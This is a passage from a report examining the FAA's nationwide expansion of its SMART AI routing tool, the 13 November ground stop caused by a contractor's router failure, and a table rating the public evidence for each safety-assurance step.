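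The GAO would be a more independent reviewer than anyone in FAA management. The request set no deadline, and the GAO had apparently published no findings on SMART by early December. Its audits can take a long time. The report on jamming and spoofing took about 17 months.

### Expansion after 50 days

The October letter describes a 90-day evaluation that was to come before any broader, nationwide deployment. Counted from 21 September, it would have ended on 20 December. The FAA expanded SMART on day 50 and didn't answer the lawmakers' questions about testing and training in its announcement.

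Bedford later said that aviation stakeholders had asked to try the tool on routes outside the Washington region. By his account, the FAA had widened the trial without declaring it a success. Widening it was reasonable, since data from 3.6 flights a day in one region could never show much about the rest of the country. But a wider trial still needs conditions set in advance.

Representative Hank Johnson asked Bedford which benchmarks would show that SMART was ready to expand. Bedford didn't name any, but replied that the FAA had embedded a safety officer in the effort and that the tool was separate from controllers' systems.

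Extending SMART to every centre at once also makes the trial harder to interpret. If the FAA had added a few centres at a time, it could have compared them with centres still without the tool. Now any change in delay or workload could come from SMART, the season, airline schedules or something else that affected the whole country, as happened three days after the expansion.

### The ground stop of 13 November

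The FAA's telecommunications network became unstable at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time on 13 November. The agency stopped departures nationwide at about 3:54 p.m. and lifted the order at 8:15 p.m. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *FAA chief explains cause of chaos that hobbled U.S. air traffic* (2026) calls it the longest nationwide ground stop since the attacks of 11 September 2001.

About 3,500 aircraft were in the air. Some radar feeds and radio frequencies kept working, and controllers and pilots brought the flights down safely. On the first day, Duffy said the problem affected all 22 en-route centres, according to AVweb's *Nationwide Ground Stop Amid ATC Communications Problems*. The FAA later put the number at 17, plus several approach control facilities. Business Standard's *US aviation shutdown explained* reports that airlines cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, though the agency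 said the ground stop did not directly cause all of them.

#### What failed

The trouble began with a router, a device that directs data through a network. L3Harris, the contractor that runs the FAA's telecommunications network, was replacing older equipment at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas. Bedford gave this account to the House subcommittee, according to Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026):

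1. On 21 October a technician tried to install the new router and failed.
2. The technician returned on 13 November, unaware that a fault in the main fibre-optic line was preventing the router from being set up properly.
3. He forced the change through.
4. This set off a flood of signals on a backup copper line, which spread through the network.

The FAA had earlier measured about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds and named a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, as a second possible source. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide* reports that L3Harris blocked traffic from both sites. Technicians also switched off a broadcasting function on about 60 similar routers.

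L3Harris emphasised a different cause, saying its investigation had found that two types of router were incompatible and that a recent change from copper to fibre had made the problem worse. On 2 December, Duffy told a Senate subcommittee that technicians had misconfigured the router, but accepted that the FAA should have supervised the contractor better, according to CBS News' *Problems at FAA run far deeper than what was blamed*. The accounts differ on who was at fault, but all place the failure in the telecommunications equipment.

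#### Was SMART involved?

Officials and the company denied it the same day. Duffy said there was "no possible way" SMART could have affected what happened, because it isn't connected to ERAM, the main computer system in the en-route centres, or to STARS, its equivalent for approach controllers. Ryan reported this in *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026), along with a statement by Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin that investigators had found no AI-related interference so far. Air Space Intelligence said neither SMART nor its other products had caused the ground stop, as Rose, Kim and Chappell reported in *FAA issues nationwide ground stop for all U.S. airports* (2026).

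Duffy's reason was incomplete, since the failure was in the network that carries data and not in ERAM or STARS. The later evidence about the router is much better because it gives a specific cause that doesn't require SMART, and because L3Harris didn't blame another company's product despite a strong incentive to do so. No independent investigation appears to have reported yet, but nothing public suggests that SMART contributed.

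The ground stop is relevant to SMART's fallback because a cloud platform can keep running while the feeds it needs are missing or out of date. House Democrats have asked what would happen if SMART failed, and the FAA should also be able to explain what SMART does when the network it depends on fails.

The Arkansas failure also shows the risk of making changes. A technician went ahead with an installation that had already failed once, and trouble on a backup line brought down much of the network. A written condition for stopping and a tested way to restore the old equipment might have limited the damage, and SMART needs both for its updates.

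### Replies after the November letter

The 24 Democrats who wrote on 24 November asked for answers by the end of the month. According to CNA, they also cited reports that the FAA might have retaliated against employees who raised safety concerns about SMART. The FAA declined to comment publicly and said it would reply to the lawmakers directly. The reports are unproven, but they matter to any safety assessment because staff who fear punishment may stop reporting bad recommendations.

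As of 3 December, the FAA does not appear to have published a written reply to either letter. In his testimony, Bedford disclosed the embedded safety officer, explained the reason for the expansion and said that validation was still under way. He gave no accuracy figures, safety measures or test reports. Larsen is in line to chair the House transportation committee in the new Congress, which would put him in a stronger position to obtain them.

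### The public evidence for each step

In the table, "publicly evidenced" means outsiders can check the point against public records or independent reporting. "Asserted" means officials have said it without publishing the evidence. "Unknown" means officials have not given a clear public answer, though the step may still have taken place.

| Assurance step | Status on 3 December 2026 | What is public |
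|---|---|---|
| Identify the rules and approve the tool | Unknown | No in-service decision or M-25-21 determination |
| Identify hazards | Unknown | No safety risk management document. NATCA says it took no part in design or testing |
| Set the assurance level | Unknown | Officials describe a planning aid, but give no severity class or assurance level |
| Test the data and models | Asserted | Bedford says validation with airlines is continuing. No error rates or test conditions |
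| Have other safety barriers in place | Publicly evidenced | Controllers, conflict alerts and on-board collision avoidance all predate SMART |
| Keep those barriers independent of SMART | Asserted | Officials say SMART is separate from controllers' systems. No analysis of overload caused by bad plans |
| Provide a fallback | Unknown | Older flow systems remain in use, but there is no published plan or exercise for an outage |
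| Make the human check effective | Asserted | The FAA describes several reviews. No figures on errors caught, time available or training |
| Introduce the tool in stages | Publicly evidenced | Use began in one region and went nationwide after 50 days |
| Set conditions for each stage | Unknown | Bedford named no benchmarks when asked |
| Measure the benefits | Asserted | 180 reroutes with average savings, but no baseline or data |
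| Monitor safety | Unknown | No published figures on overloads, workload or losses of separation |
| Log recommendations and overrides | Unknown | Lawmakers asked how the FAA records them. No public answer |
| Obtain an independent review | Unknown | Lawmakers have requested a GAO audit. No findings |
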